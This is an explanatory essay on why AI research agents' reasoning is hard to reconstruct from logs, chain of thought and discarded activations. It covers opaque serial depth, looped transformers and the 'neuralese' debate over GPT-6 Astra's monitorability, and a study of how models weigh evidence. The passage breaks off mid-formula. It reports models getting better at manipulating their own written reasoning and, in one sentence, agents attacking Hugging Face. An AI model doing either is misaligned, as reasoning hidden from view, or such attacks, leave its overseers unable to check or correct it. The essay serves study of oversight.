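# Why the reasoning behind an AI research agent's conclusions is hard to reconstruct

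## What a research agent does and what it leaves behind

An AI research agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can search the literature, write and run code, carry out experiments and report a conclusion. Scientists already use such agents for literature searches, data analysis and programming, and some systems carry a project from the first idea to a finished manuscript. The reasons for an agent's conclusion are hard to recover. The model weighs evidence partly through calculations inside its network, and the software normally discards the numbers they produce. The text and files that remain show what the agent did and wrote, but they do not reliably show why it reached its conclusion. Lotz and Wenzel (2026) add in *Research with AI Agents* that, in complex systems, the recorded sequences of reasoning steps and tool calls are too long for people to review.

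*Autonomous Research Agents* (Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues, 2026) uses "agent" only for systems that carry out at least one stage of research and choose the next action within that stage without a human. A language model is not an agent in this sense when a scientist types a question, reads the reply and decides what to ask next.

SPARK, a pathology system from Cologne that Lotz and Wenzel describe, is a fairly modest agent. Its language model proposed hypotheses about which features of a tissue sample matter and wrote code to measure those features. The measurements then helped to predict a genetic property of the tumour. Pathologists had narrowed the search beforehand by limiting the hypotheses to a few cell types and tissue regions. *Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes a much more ambitious system, with six agents for generating ideas, forming hypotheses, planning experiments,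 evaluating outputs, revising and outlining the paper. A separate coding agent did the implementation and wrote the paper. The six agents read and wrote files in a shared project folder, and each chose which files to consult.

### The loop

Every such system is built around a language model, which reads text and writes more of it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model cannot open a file or run a program itself, so surrounding software, which engineers call a scaffold or harness, does this for it. Ríos-García, Alampara and colleagues (2026) describe how the two work in a cycle in *AI scientists produce results without reasoning scientifically*. The scaffold assembles a prompt with the task and a description of the available tools. The model then writes an action, which may be a tool call, a step of reasoning or a final answer. If the action is a tool call, the scaffold executes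 it and adds the result to the conversation history. The model reads the longer text and writes its next action, and the cycle repeats until the model gives a final answer or the run reaches its step limit.

In their notation, the agent's state at step *t* is *s*ₜ = (*P*, *h*ₜ), where *P* is the task prompt and *h*ₜ is the history of earlier actions, tool outputs and observations. The model chooses its next action using only this state and its weights, the fixed numbers it acquired in training. A file that the agent wrote an hour ago can influence the next step only if the file's contents, or some trace of them, are in the text that the model reads.

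That text is the model's context. Engineers at Anthropic list its components as system instructions, tools, external data and the message history. It grows with every step, and its maximum size, the context window, covers both what the model reads and what it writes. OpenAI's *Unrolling the Codex agent loop* notes that the company's coding agent can make hundreds of tool calls in a single turn and fill the window. Developers therefore prune the context during the run. *Context engineering* (He, 2026) compares several ways to do this, including compaction, which replaces a stretch of history with a summary, and tool clearing, which removes old tool results. The final context of a long run is therefore an incomplete record of the text the model worked from earlier.

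Long runs are common in research. *Research-Native by Construction* (2026), which draws on 35 complete campaigns with one science agent, describes a project that lasts for days, spans dozens of separately started agent runs and uses hundreds of millions of tokens, while a person attends to it for a few minutes every few hours. According to the paper, most existing science agents consist of a general agent loop, some tools for the field and a prompt with instructions to be rigorous. This design doesn't require the agent to record how it weighs its evidence.

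### An example: does the treatment work?

Suppose someone asks an agent whether a treatment works. The agent gets the results of three experiments, of which A and B favour the treatment and C contradicts them. The agent then writes in its report that the treatment "probably works, 80%".

Each of the three results entered the context as text after a tool call, so the model could read all of them when it wrote its report. At some point before it arrived at 80%, it gave more weight to A and B than to C. Perhaps C had a small sample and the agent discounted it. C may also have had no effect on the figure, or the figure may depend more on what the model learned in training about similar treatments than on any of the three experiments. The sentence in the report is consistent with each of these explanations.

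For some kinds of result, the agent's reasoning hardly matters. If an agent writes a program, its users can test the program without knowing how the agent thought of it. Lotz and Wenzel find that agents bring the greatest gains where people can set a criterion in advance and check the result against it automatically. No such test can show whether a single judgement of 80% is right or wrong, so a doctor who has to decide how far to trust that judgement has good reason to ask how the agent interpreted experiment C.

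### What survives the run

The records of a run come from different places, and some exist only if a developer has arranged to keep them. A saved copy of the context is the most complete record of what the model had to work with, provided the software saves a copy at each step and not only at the end.

The chain of thought is the text that a model writes to itself before it acts or answers. Some designs produce more of it than others. Ríos-García and colleagues tested two scaffolds, one in which the model writes reasoning and tool calls in a single stream of text, and one in which it issues structured tool calls. To study how the agents reasoned, they used only the runs from the first, because those contained explicit reasoning steps. Even where the text exists, it may not be faithful, meaning that the stated explanation may not fully match what produced the answer. *Can AI Scientists Change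 Their Minds?* (2026) warns that visible reasoning gives no privileged access to the hidden computation, and a Quanta Magazine essay for general readers, *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026), calls the science of AI reasoning "far from settled".

The surrounding software writes the execution log, which records model calls and tool calls with their inputs, results and times. In *Artifact-centered Claim-aware Observability for Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Yin, Du and colleagues (2026) give the example of a workflow with more than 800 events over about six hours. They consider such a log necessary but insufficient, because it does not identify the scientific claims in a report or connect them to the measurements behind them. What a log contains also depends on where the logging takes place. *ExecWeave* (2026) describes a coding agent that delegates a task to a second agent,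 which starts a program that reads files and contacts a server. An agent-level log contains the request, the delegation and the tool call. An operating-system log contains the processes, file accesses and network connections, but a process number does not show which agent, if any, was responsible for the process.

Artifacts are the files and objects the agent produced, such as code, tables, figures, plans and drafts. The self-report is the agent's account of its work, whether a closing summary or a full paper. Readers usually see the self-report first, and often see nothing else.

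None of these records includes the activations, the numbers the network computes from the context to produce each token. Software normally discards them during the run. In the treatment example, the records would contain roughly the following about experiment C.

| Record | Where it comes from | What it would hold about experiment C |
|---|---|---|
| Context | The scaffold, which assembles it at each step | The result of C as the model read it, next to those of A and B |
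| Chain of thought | The model | Perhaps a remark that C had few patients and deserves less weight |
| Execution log | The surrounding software | The call that obtained C, its inputs, its result and the time |
| Artifacts | The agent, through its tools | A script that analysed C, or a row in a table of results |
| Self-report | The model | A sentence about C in the report, or no mention of it |
| Activations | The network, during each run over the context | Whatever effect C had on the figure of 80%, until the software discards them |

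Developers choose how much of this to keep. *OpenDiscoveryTrace* is a public collection of 558 complete agent runs on 124 scientific tasks, with nine fields for every step, including the agent's thoughts, tool calls, observations, errors and confidence. The confidence field is the agent's own estimate, so even this detailed record contains some self-report. *From Agent Traces to Trust* (2026), a survey, proposes labels for where a link in the record comes from. A link is *instrumented* if the software emitted it during the run, *inferred* if a person or a model assigned it afterwards, and *declared* if the agent asserted it.

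Outsiders usually get much less than this. Of the 24 runnable research systems that Ding and colleagues examined, 83% release their code, but only 38% release the execution traces or random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's chance choices) needed to reproduce a run. Some developers no doubt hold logs they have never released, but readers of their papers can't consult them.

### DENDRAL and the inspectable program

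Early AI in science did not have this difficulty. In 1965 Edward Feigenbaum, Joshua Lederberg and Carl Djerassi developed DENDRAL, a program that inferred the structure of a molecule from its mass spectrum, a measurement of the masses of the molecule and its fragments. The program generated candidate structures, compared them with the spectrum and eliminated those that did not match. Ríos-García and colleagues open their study with DENDRAL because its knowledge was written as explicit rules and every step of its inference could be inspected. If the program rejected a structure, a chemist could look for the rule that excluded it. The program did not contain the reasons for believing that rule, which came from the knowledge of Djerassi and other chemists.

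Later machines kept this property while taking on more of the work. The Robot Scientist project built Adam, which in 2009 became the first machine to discover new scientific knowledge autonomously. According to Ding and colleagues, the project's systems logged hypotheses and their provenance, the record of where a result came from, in machine-readable form. The loss of an inspectable record therefore came with the language model rather than with automation itself. A language model's behaviour derives from statistical regularities it learned in training, and it contains no list of rules for a chemist to consult.

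Ríos-García and colleagues conclude that the process by which today's agents reach scientific conclusions is "largely inaccessible to scrutiny". Their own method suggests that this is a little too sweeping. They classify the steps in the agents' written reasoning as hypotheses, tests, belief updates and so on, which would be pointless unless the text carried some information about how the agents work.

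### Three meanings of "reconstructing the reasoning"

Listing a program's steps, repeating its calculation and explaining how each piece of evidence affected its conclusion are nearly the same task when the program is DENDRAL, but they are separate tasks when it is a language model. Someone who has completed one of them for a language model may have made no progress on the others.

A good execution log is enough to recover the agent's sequence of actions, without looking inside the model. It would record, for example, that the agent obtained A, then B, then C, and then wrote the report.

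Replay means feeding the recorded context through the same model again to recompute the activations that the software discarded. It requires the exact text and the same weights, and small differences in software or hardware can change the result. Users of commercial models do not normally have the weights. Even a perfect replay produces a very large set of numbers, none of them labeled as relating to experiment C.

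The doctor in the example wants to know how the agent weighed the evidence, including how much each experiment contributed to the 80% and what the agent would have concluded without C or with a fourth experiment that agreed with C. *Same Answer, Different Future* (2026) distinguishes the *content* of a belief, which is what the belief predicts now, from its *weight*, which is how many new observations the prediction is worth. Two agents whose beliefs have the same content but different weights may both report 80%, and one may abandon that figure after a single further failure while the other barely changes it. The reported number does not show this difference.

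*From Agent Traces to Trust* similarly distinguishes the steps of a run, which software can log, from links that depend on someone's judgement, such as which finding supported which claim. An arrow from experiment A to the conclusion is therefore a different kind of evidence from a timestamp, even when both appear in the same diagram.

### A strong and a weak form of the claim

The claim that an agent's reasoning cannot be reconstructed has a strong form and a weak form. The strong form is that no record of the reasoning exists and nobody can make one. The weak form is that the usual records do not contain the reasoning, though extra work during the run or afterwards might supply it.

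Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) come close to the strong form. They foresee a flood of technically fluent papers whose chain of inference "cannot be reconstructed, audited, or falsified", because the reasoning and tool actions behind them are opaque. Yet they also specify what an agent would have to capture to be auditable, and they propose a format for recording provenance. That proposal makes sense only if the opacity comes from how people now build agents and is not permanent.

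*Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) states the weak form more carefully. It argues that a saved computational state does not, in general, permit a faithful reconstruction of the reasoning unless the system also captured that reasoning at the time, though it expressly denies that extracting the reasoning from the state is logically impossible. One argument is that the same saved action may have served different purposes. The model may never have stated its purpose, and a purpose that it did state may be a rationalisation after the fact. The thesis covers only reconstruction in a standard format that permits comparison across runs. An investigator examining a single report could do without that format and might still learn a good deal about the report.

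A single successful reconstruction would refute the strong form. An ordinary log already provides one for the sequence of actions, but it is much less clear whether the agent's weighing of evidence can be reconstructed. The weak form concerns only the contexts, logs, files and reports that a run ordinarily leaves behind, so a laboratory that recovered that weighing with full access to a model would not refute it.

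## How the model computes between words, and what is kept

Each token of an agent's report requires a forward pass, which is one run of the network over the context. The activations that software discards are intermediate results of these passes. Nearly all current language models are transformers, a type of network that researchers at Google introduced in 2017. The main steps of a forward pass are much the same in all transformers, so Llama 3.1 8B can serve as an example. It is a fairly small model from Meta, with about 8 billion weights, and its dimensions are public.

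### One forward pass

Suppose the agent in the treatment example has written "the treatment probably works," and is about to write a number. Software has already split the context into tokens. The network looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token. According to *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), the vectors in the 8B model have 4,096 numbers each. At this stage a token's vector doesn't depend on the surrounding text, so "failed" has the same vector in the results of experiment C and in a software error message.

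The vectors then pass through 32 layers. According to Sebastian Raschka, who writes about language model design, each layer contains attention, a feedforward network, normalization and shortcut connections. Attention moves information between positions in the text, while the feedforward network transforms the vector at each position separately. Normalization keeps the numbers in a workable range. The shortcut connections add each step's result to the existing vector instead of replacing it.

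For attention, the network computes three shorter vectors at every position: a query, a key and a value. It compares the query *q*ᵢ at position *i* with the key *k*ⱼ at each position *j* up to and including *i*. The softmax function turns these comparisons into weights:

*a*ᵢⱼ = exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ⱼ / √*d*) / Σₘ exp(*q*ᵢ · *k*ₘ / √*d*)

Here *d* is the length of a query or key, which is 128 in this model. The sum runs over every position *m* from the start of the text to *i*. The weights are positive and add up to 1. The output for position *i* is the weighted sum of the values, Σⱼ *a*ᵢⱼ*v*ⱼ. If the text had only three positions, one each for experiments A, B and C, and their scaled scores were 2, 2 and 0, A and B would get weights of about 47% each and C about 6%.

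Each layer makes 32 such comparisons in parallel, in units called heads, each with its own queries. So by the later layers, the vector at "failed" may also carry information about which experiment failed and how many patients it had. The vector at the end of the text combines information from everything before it.

After the last layer, the network converts that final vector into a score for each of the roughly 128,000 tokens in its vocabulary. A second softmax turns the scores into probabilities. It might give 40% to "80", 25% to "75" and 20% to "70", and divide the rest among the other tokens. Software then draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and starts the next pass.

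If the draw produces "80", a reader of the report cannot tell that "70" was half as likely. The 40% is the chance that the model writes "80" at this point in the sentence, not a measure of how strongly the evidence supports the treatment.

### The key-value cache

The keys and values at earlier positions do not change when the text grows, so software stores them in a key-value cache instead of recomputing them for every new token. For each new token, the network computes one new query, key and value per head (or per group of heads) in each layer, and compares the query with the stored keys. The cache does not hold the old queries, the attention weights or the probabilities of tokens that the model did not write.

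The cache passes information from one step to the next in addition to the written token. The model may start to discount experiment C while it reads C's results, long before it starts writing its report. The keys and values at those positions can carry this discounting forward, and the model can use it when it writes "80", even if the visible text never mentions it.

Software discards the cache when the model finishes its reply, although some services keep it for a while so that the next step of an agent's loop can reuse it. If the cache is gone by then, the service rebuilds it from the text. After compaction, the service rebuilds it from the shortened text, so anything the model had computed about the removed passages but not put into the summary no longer affects the run.

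### How much the software discards

The sizes below are estimated from the published dimensions, assuming that each number takes up 16 bits (2 bytes), a common format. One KiB is 1,024 bytes.

| What | Calculation for one token | Per token | For 100,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outputs of the layers | 32 layers × 4,096 numbers × 2 bytes | 256 KiB | about 26 GB |
| Key-value cache | 32 layers × 8 key-value heads × 128 numbers × 2 (key and value) × 2 bytes | 128 KiB | about 13 GB |
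| The token itself | log₂ of 128,000 possible tokens | at most 17 bits | about 0.2 MB |

The model has 32 attention heads, but the cache has 8 key-value heads because four attention heads share each set of keys and values. Meta chose this arrangement partly to make the cache smaller. With 32 separate sets, the cache would take up 512 KiB per token.

By this count, the layers produce over 120,000 times as many bits as the output token contains. The count leaves out much of the calculation. Inside each layer, the feedforward network expands the vector to 14,336 numbers before shrinking it again, and counting those numbers would add another 896 KiB per token.

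The ratio of 120,000 overstates how much reasoning the model does relative to its text. Each layer adds to the vector it receives, so the outputs of neighbouring layers overlap heavily, and many of the stored digits make no difference to any token. The text and the weights also determine the activations, so an exact replay could recover them, and in information theory's terms they contain no additional information.

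The figure of 17 bits for the token is also an upper limit. It assumes that all tokens are equally likely, whereas a token with a probability of 40% carries only about 1.3 bits of information. These numbers show why the text cannot serve as a copy of the calculation, but they do not measure how much of the calculation concerned experiment C. That part might be only a small change in a few vectors.

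### Attention weights as an explanation

Attention weights are percentages attached to pieces of the text, so they look like a promising place to find that change. One might take a 6% weight on experiment C to mean that C contributed 6% of the conclusion.

The model computes 1,024 separate sets of attention weights for every token, one for each of the 32 heads in each of its 32 layers, so C has no single weight. For a token that comes after 100,000 others, this makes about 100 million weights. One head may give C almost all of its weight while another gives it almost none, and an average over the heads would hide the difference.

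A weight also doesn't reflect the size or content of the value vector it multiplies. If the value vector for C is ten times as long as those for A and B, C adds more to the output with a weight of 6% than A does with 47%. The feedforward networks and later layers may then amplify that contribution, cancel it or reverse its effect. After the first layer, a position can also hold information about words other than its own. The model might collect the results of all three experiments at the full stop that follows them, and a later head that uses those results would then put its weight on the full stop.

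Since Jain and Wallace published *Attention is not Explanation* in 2019, researchers have argued about whether attention weights explain a model's predictions. Jain and Wallace studied older networks that read a text word by word and then applied a single attention step, on tasks such as classifying film reviews. The attention weights often differed from other measures of which words mattered. In many cases, Jain and Wallace could also substitute very different weights and get almost the same prediction.

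In *Attention is not not Explanation* (2019), Wiegreffe and Pinter objected that Jain and Wallace had changed the attention weights for one text at a time and left the rest of the trained network alone, even though a network learns the two together. When Wiegreffe and Pinter trained complete networks to imitate the original predictions with different attention, the new weights were less useful to a simpler model than the originals. They argued that attention can provide *an* explanation, and that whether this is enough depends on what someone wants from an explanation. A doctor who wants to know what moved this particular figure to 80% needs more than a plausible account.

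Later work on transformers supports the caution. *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues, 2020) found that the language model BERT often gave high weights to separator marks and punctuation, but these tokens contributed little because their value vectors were so small. *Efficient Streaming Language Models with Attention Sinks* (Xiao, Tian and colleagues, 2023) found that large models put a lot of weight on the first few tokens of a text, whatever those tokens mean. Softmax forces the weights to add up to 1, so a head must assign weight to some tokens even when none are relevant.

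Attention weights are still useful for tracing the routes information may have taken. If a head gives a position zero weight, it takes nothing directly from that position. A high weight can suggest where some information went, but only an experiment on the network can show that the conclusion depended on that information.

### How far the model can compute without writing

An ordinary transformer can move information forward through the text and upward through its layers, but not back down. If layer 25 produces an intermediate result, later positions can use it only from layer 26 onward, with only a few layers left. To put the result through the whole network again, the model has to write something, because written tokens enter at the first layer. *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) uses this to explain why models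 need written reasoning, or chain of thought, for hard tasks.

A model's *opaque serial depth* is the length of the longest calculation it can do without a readable step in between. Measuring it involves breaking the network down into simple operations, most of which combine two numbers, and counting the operations in the longest series where each has to wait for the one before. Operations that can run at the same time add no depth. Adding eight numbers, for example, takes three rounds, which reduce them to four sums, then two, then one. In general, a sum of *n* numbers takes about log₂ *n* rounds.

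A longer context adds little depth to an ordinary transformer because attention can sum over all *T* tokens in about log₂ *T* rounds per layer. For Google's open-weight Gemma 3 models at their maximum context length, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculate upper limits on depth of 4,490 operations for the smallest version and 11,662 for the largest. These are upper limits because the same calculation might be arranged to have less depth.

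Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, define a closely related measure with slightly different basic operations. For a standard transformer with *L* layers, vectors of length *d* and a text of *S* tokens, the depth is roughly

*L* × (4⌈log₂ *d*⌉ + ⌈log₂ *S*⌉ + 17),

where the brackets mean rounding up. For Llama 3.1 8B and 100,000 tokens, this gives 32 × (48 + 17 + 17), or 2,624 operations in a row. A model can certainly compare three experimental results within that limit. A long derivation, in which every step needs the result of the last, is more likely to require writing.

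A whole agent run has no greater depth than one forward pass at full context length, provided the model passes its intermediate results through text. According to Sheffield and colleagues, this holds even when the agent summarises its context, saves written notes or exchanges messages with other agents. Their measure counts any text as readable if its tokens come from the model's original training on human material, even if later training has turned the chain of thought into gibberish. They accept this weakness so that developers can calculate the measure before training.

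### Recurrent depth

A developer can increase a model's depth by adding layers, or by sending the vectors through some of the same layers several times before the model writes a token. Researchers call the second method recurrent depth, and a model that uses it is a looped transformer. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* gives the example of a four-layer network that goes through layers 2 and 3 three times. The vectors pass through layers 1, 2, 3, 2, 3, 2, 3 and 4, so the network does eight layers of processing with the weights of only four.

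Raschka describes two models that reuse their layers. Nanbeige4.2-3B runs its 22 layers twice, and Ouro-Thinking 2.6B runs its 48 layers four times, which makes 192 layer passes. Each repeated pass needs its own entries in the key-value cache because its vectors differ from those of the earlier passes. If Llama 3.1 8B ran all its layers twice, each token's layer outputs would grow to 512 KiB and its cache to 256 KiB. The model's depth would double to 5,248 operations, but the token would still have at most 17 bits.

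A looped model can write a chain of thought like any other model, but it does more computation between one token and the next. Astral Codex Ten argues that this is no worse for oversight than building an ordinary network with the same total depth. That seems right when the depths are equal, but a developer can make a looped model deeper by adding loops, without making it larger. Raschka describes a 2025 experiment with a network of 3.5 billion weights in which whoever ran the model could choose 8, 32 or 64 loops.

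Some designs remove the limit. In the full-bandwidth transformer, proposed in August 2026, the network's final vector for one token becomes part of its input for the next. Intermediate results can then return to the bottom of the network without first being turned into a word, so the hidden calculation can continue for the length of the text. A looped transformer could have a similar effect if its early passes over a new token could read cache entries from the late passes over previous tokens. The number of loops per token would then be a poor measure of the calculation's total depth.

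### What is known about GPT-6 Astra

Recurrent depth became a public controversy two days before OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The Information's *OpenAI Technique in ‘Astra’ Model Sparks Security Concerns* reported that a new technique had improved the model but would make it reveal less of its thinking. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, said that if this was true it "may be the single worst development for AI security/safety to date" (Hashim, 2026, *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*). "Neuralese" is an informal name for reasoning that a model does in its activations rather than in words.

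Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, responded within hours that the depth of the computation graph of OpenAI's frontier models, including Astra, was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". This is the company's most specific public statement on the matter, and it does not mention loops. Raschka considers it highly likely that Astra uses loops, but notes that OpenAI had not confirmed it and that a model with twice as many ordinary layers would also fit Pachocki's words. In November, Sheffield and colleagues still attributed the claim to press reports.

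Other accounts treat it as settled. Kahn (2026), in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model could make future*, writes that OpenAI used recurrent depth in part of the model, and that its researchers said they had limited it to keep the reasoning legible. He also writes that a looped transformer produces no text except its final answer. This is wrong for looped models in general and for Astra, whose chain of thought OpenAI monitors. Understanding AI's *OpenAI’s ironic credibility problem*, from October, likewise says that OpenAI changed its architecture so models can compute for longer before each token.

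Several critics Kahn interviewed worried less about Astra than about other companies adopting the technique and taking it further, until nobody could read how their models reasoned. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network pointed out that investigators had relied on written reasoning to work out what happened in July, when OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face. He thought that moving away from written reasoning would be "the wrong direction".

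OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) acknowledges that Astra's chain of thought is harder to monitor than that of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, but the cause is disputed. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) gives three reasons for the decline: models increasingly mix their reasoning with tool use and communication that developers have to supervise, they have become better at manipulating their own reasoning, and improved pretraining has made them much more capable without written reasoning. He had said earlier that the trend did not depend on changes in architecture.

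The third reason is hard to separate from the critics' explanation, because greater depth would also help a model do more without writing. Sheffield and colleagues call the cause unclear and consider the public evidence consistent with a significant role for depth. They also show that the comparison with GPT-4 is less reassuring than it sounds, because OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been somewhat shallower than GPT-4. Astra could then be two or three times as deep as those models without contradicting Pachocki. Raschka is more sceptical and thinks a capable model may write shorter reasoning simply because it makes fewer mistakes and needs to backtrack less often.

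OpenAI has since released a successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, whose system card (the developer's safety report) thezvi reviews in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. OpenAI says in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that it evaluates how well it can monitor its models both during training and before deployment. Sheffield and colleagues want developers to publish how deep their models are as well. To resolve the argument about Astra, OpenAI would have to say how deep the model is compared with GPT-5.6 Sol, how many loops it uses, if any, and whether its cache lets hidden calculations continue from one token to the next.

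## Why a conclusion does not show how the evidence was weighed

An agent can arrive at "probably works, 80%" in very different ways. Suppose that, before anyone runs an experiment, the treatment is as likely to work as not, so the starting odds are 1 to 1. The results of experiments A and B are each four times as likely if the treatment works as if it doesn't, so each favours it 4 to 1. Experiment C counts against it 4 to 1. If the experiments are independent, Bayes' rule lets us calculate the final odds by multiplying the starting odds by the ratio for each experiment.

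Agent 1 counts all three experiments and gets 1 × 4 × 4 × ¼ = 4, or odds of 4 to 1, which is 80%. Agent 2 decides that B reports the same patients as A and that C used a faulty instrument, so it leaves out both and gets 1 × 4 = 4, which is also 80%.

C is then withdrawn. Agent 1 drops C's factor of ¼, so its odds rise to 16 to 1, or 94%. Agent 2 never counted C, so it stays at 80%. If B had instead been shown to duplicate A, agent 1 would have fallen to even odds, or 50%, and agent 2 would again have stayed at 80%.

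The correct figure depends on facts about B and C:

| | C is sound | C is faulty |
|---|---|---|
| B is independent of A | 80% | 94% |
| B duplicates A | 50% | 80% |

Agent 1's assumptions match the upper left cell, and agent 2's match the lower right. If B duplicates A and C is sound, the figure both agents report is 30 percentage points too high, and a reader who sees only that figure cannot tell.

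The figure leaves so much open because it supplies one equation for several unknowns. Take one 4-to-1 experiment as the unit of evidence, and let *a*, *b* and *c* be the weights that an agent gives to the three experiments, from 0 (ignored) to 1 (fully counted). Let *p* be the agent's starting view in the same units. A report of 80% then means only that

*p* + *a* + *b* − *c* = 1.

For agent 1, *p* is 0 and all three weights are 1. For agent 2, *a* is 1 and the rest are 0. An agent that ignored all three experiments and relied on what it had learned in training about similar treatments could have *p* = 1 and would also report 80%. Infinitely many other combinations also give 80%.

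New evidence doesn't always reveal that two agents weighed the earlier evidence differently. A fourth experiment that favours the treatment 4 to 1 would move both agents 1 and 2 to 94%. Removing a piece of evidence can make their conclusions differ, but only if they had weighed that piece differently.

### Content and weight

Agents 1 and 2 disagree about which experiments count. Even agents that agree about that may hold the same 80% estimate more or less firmly. *Same Answer, Different Future*, by Weihan Li and colleagues, shows how to measure how firmly an agent holds an estimate.

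One example is a coin whose probability of heads is unknown. An ideal observer who considers every probability equally likely at first, and then sees *k* heads in *n* tosses, predicts heads on the next toss with probability (*k* + 1)/(*n* + 2). One head in two tosses gives 50%, and so do twenty heads in forty. If the next toss is heads, the first prediction rises to 60% and the second only to 51%. Both predictions were 50% before that toss, but the weight of evidence behind them was 2 tosses in one case and 40 in the other.

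People don't handle this distinction perfectly either. As Li and colleagues note, human confidence follows the strength of evidence more than its weight.

To measure weight in a language model, they give it old evidence with a share π of heads, add *m* new tosses with a share κ of heads, and ask for an estimate. Over many such cases they fit the equation

estimate = constant + *a*π + *S*κ.

Here *a* is the influence that the old evidence still has, and *S* is the influence of the new tosses. The weight is

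*w* = *m* × *a*/*S*.

For an ideal observer with 64 old tosses and 16 new ones, *a* is 64/82 and *S* is 16/82, so *w* is 64. The remaining 2/82 comes from the observer's starting view. *w* is lower for a model that reacts too strongly to new tosses and higher for one that barely reacts.

### The coin study

Li and colleagues tested nine open-weight models with 8 to 397 billion parameters. Some prompts listed coin tosses one by one, and others gave only the counts, such as 48 heads and 16 tails. The order of the tosses doesn't matter for a coin, so an ideal observer would treat both formats as the same evidence. The models answered either how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses or how probable heads is on the next toss. These two questions also have the same correct answer.

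Across the nine models, 64 tosses were worth 20 to 53 tosses as a record and 9 to 151 as a summary. Four of the models show how irregular the results were:

| Model | Record, next 100 tosses | Summary, next 100 tosses | Record, next toss | Summary, next toss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B | 24 | 128 | 53 | 42 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 38 | 151 | 28 | 107 |
| Qwen3-235B | 34 | 100 | 28 | 32 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 20 | 9 | 27 | 25 |

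Every figure in the table should be 64, and larger models came no closer to that. When the question was about the next toss, the three largest models gave a record and its summary nearly the same weight, but they counted each as only 21 to 32 tosses.

In a simpler comparison that doesn't need the formula, the researchers picked cases in which a record and a summary of 64 tosses led a model to estimates within two percentage points of each other, then added the same 16 tosses to both. The estimates then separated in five of the six models that they ran on their own machines. In four of these, the estimate based on the summary moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far as the one based on the record. In the fifth, Qwen3.8-27B, the estimate based on the record moved 2.5 times as far as the one based on the summary.

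Layout mattered as well. Sixteen new tosses changed Llama 3.1 8B's prediction of the next outcome when they appeared on a separate line, but had no effect when they continued the line of the old record. Sixteen tosses given as a count moved the estimates about twice as far as the same tosses written out. A research agent's tools also return results in many formats, and few developers consider how a format will affect the agent's beliefs when they choose it.

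To explain these results, Li and colleagues propose that the models keep no running count of their evidence and instead make a new estimate from the text they attend to each time they answer. They tested this in Llama 3.1 8B by hiding the first 48 of 64 tosses from every position after the record. The model had processed the last 16 tosses with the first 48 in view, so the key-value cache could still have carried a running total forward. The record's influence on the model's prediction fell to 34% of its former value, and the weight fell from 14 tosses to 4, so the cache evidently carried little of a running total.

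A second test is less conclusive. The researchers changed a prediction directly by adding a vector to the model's activations. In the two 8-billion-parameter models, sixteen new tosses removed most of the change, while a neutral passage about a town library left it in place, which fits a belief with no evidence behind it in the text. In Qwen3.8-27B, however, the change survived about as well as a belief based on real tosses. This may be because most of that model's layers pass a running state forward instead of attending to all earlier positions, but other differences between the models could also explain it.

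The researchers wrote down seven predictions before they ran the three mid-sized models. Predictions about what the weight depends on held in five of six cases, but predictions about exactly how it depends on those factors held in only three of eight. The finding that weight varies with presentation is therefore more secure than any rule about which presentation makes a belief firmer.

### What changes when the model writes out the counts

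All the figures above are for models that answered directly. When Li and colleagues let three of them reason in writing first, 64 tosses counted as 58 to 67 tosses, whether they came as a record or a summary. The models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and calculated a proportion from the total.

The models sometimes miscounted a long record, and these mistakes suggest that the written numbers determined the answer. In 183 of Qwen3.8-27B's runs, the miscount implied a different answer from the true count, and in 179 of those the model gave the answer that followed from the miscount. A reader of the text could therefore reconstruct the calculation in these runs, including the error, though written reasoning may not be this faithful elsewhere.

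Newer commercial models also did better. Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave 64 tosses a weight of 58 to 66, whether they saw a record or a summary. GPT-6 Sol gave the record a weight of 67 to 72 but the summary only 39 to 49. Outsiders can see only the three models' replies, and Claude's reasoning can't be switched off, so the study can't show whether the models weigh evidence well internally or count it first.

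A coin task is far from real research. The tosses are independent, each counts the same, and an exact correct answer exists. Nobody can say exactly how much a clinical trial should count, and a research agent can't restore the right weight by counting papers. The task was also a single question to a model, not a long run with tools. It is still useful because nothing about the tosses justifies weighing them differently. If a model gives different weights to the same 64 tosses when only the presentation changes, its weighing of three clinical experiments may well depend on presentation too.

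### Summaries in a long run

Agents that compress their context replace a record with a summary, much as in the coin study. Suppose agent 1 fills its context window, and compaction replaces its notes on A, B and C with the sentence "Evidence so far favours the treatment, about 80%." The summary preserves the agent's belief. If C is then withdrawn, the agent should move to 94%, but it can't tell from the summary whether the 80% includes C, so it would have to find the experiments again or guess.

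A longer summary could list the experiments and how much each one counted. Li and colleagues warn that even this may not be enough, because a stated count preserves the weight only if the model uses it in its calculations. A developer cannot correct the error in weighting with a fixed adjustment, because some models gave summaries too much weight and others too little. The final context therefore lacks the original evidence and contains a summary that may have influenced the agent more or less than that evidence would have.

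Some evidence from research agents suggests that the loss matters. *YouRA* (2026) describes a system that keeps a persistent record of its hypotheses, evidence, test outcomes and past failures. When its developers replaced the record with a short summary at each stage, the system's overall scores fell on a set of ten research tasks. With two of the three underlying models, it then scored below both rival systems. However, four language models judged the results. The change also removed several kinds of information at once, so the drop can't be attributed to lost evidence alone.

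### When sources disagree

A research agent often reads a paper that reports one thing and then obtains data that point to another. In the coin study, Li and colleagues gave the models a small version of this conflict. They told the models that a source had reported a certain probability of heads, and that the source's past reports had been accurate either 95% or 55% of the time. The models then saw tosses that could contradict the report.

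An ideal observer handles this by asking how likely the source is to be right. Let *r* be its reliability, *s* the probability it reported, and *k* the number of heads in *m* new tosses. The chance that the source is right becomes

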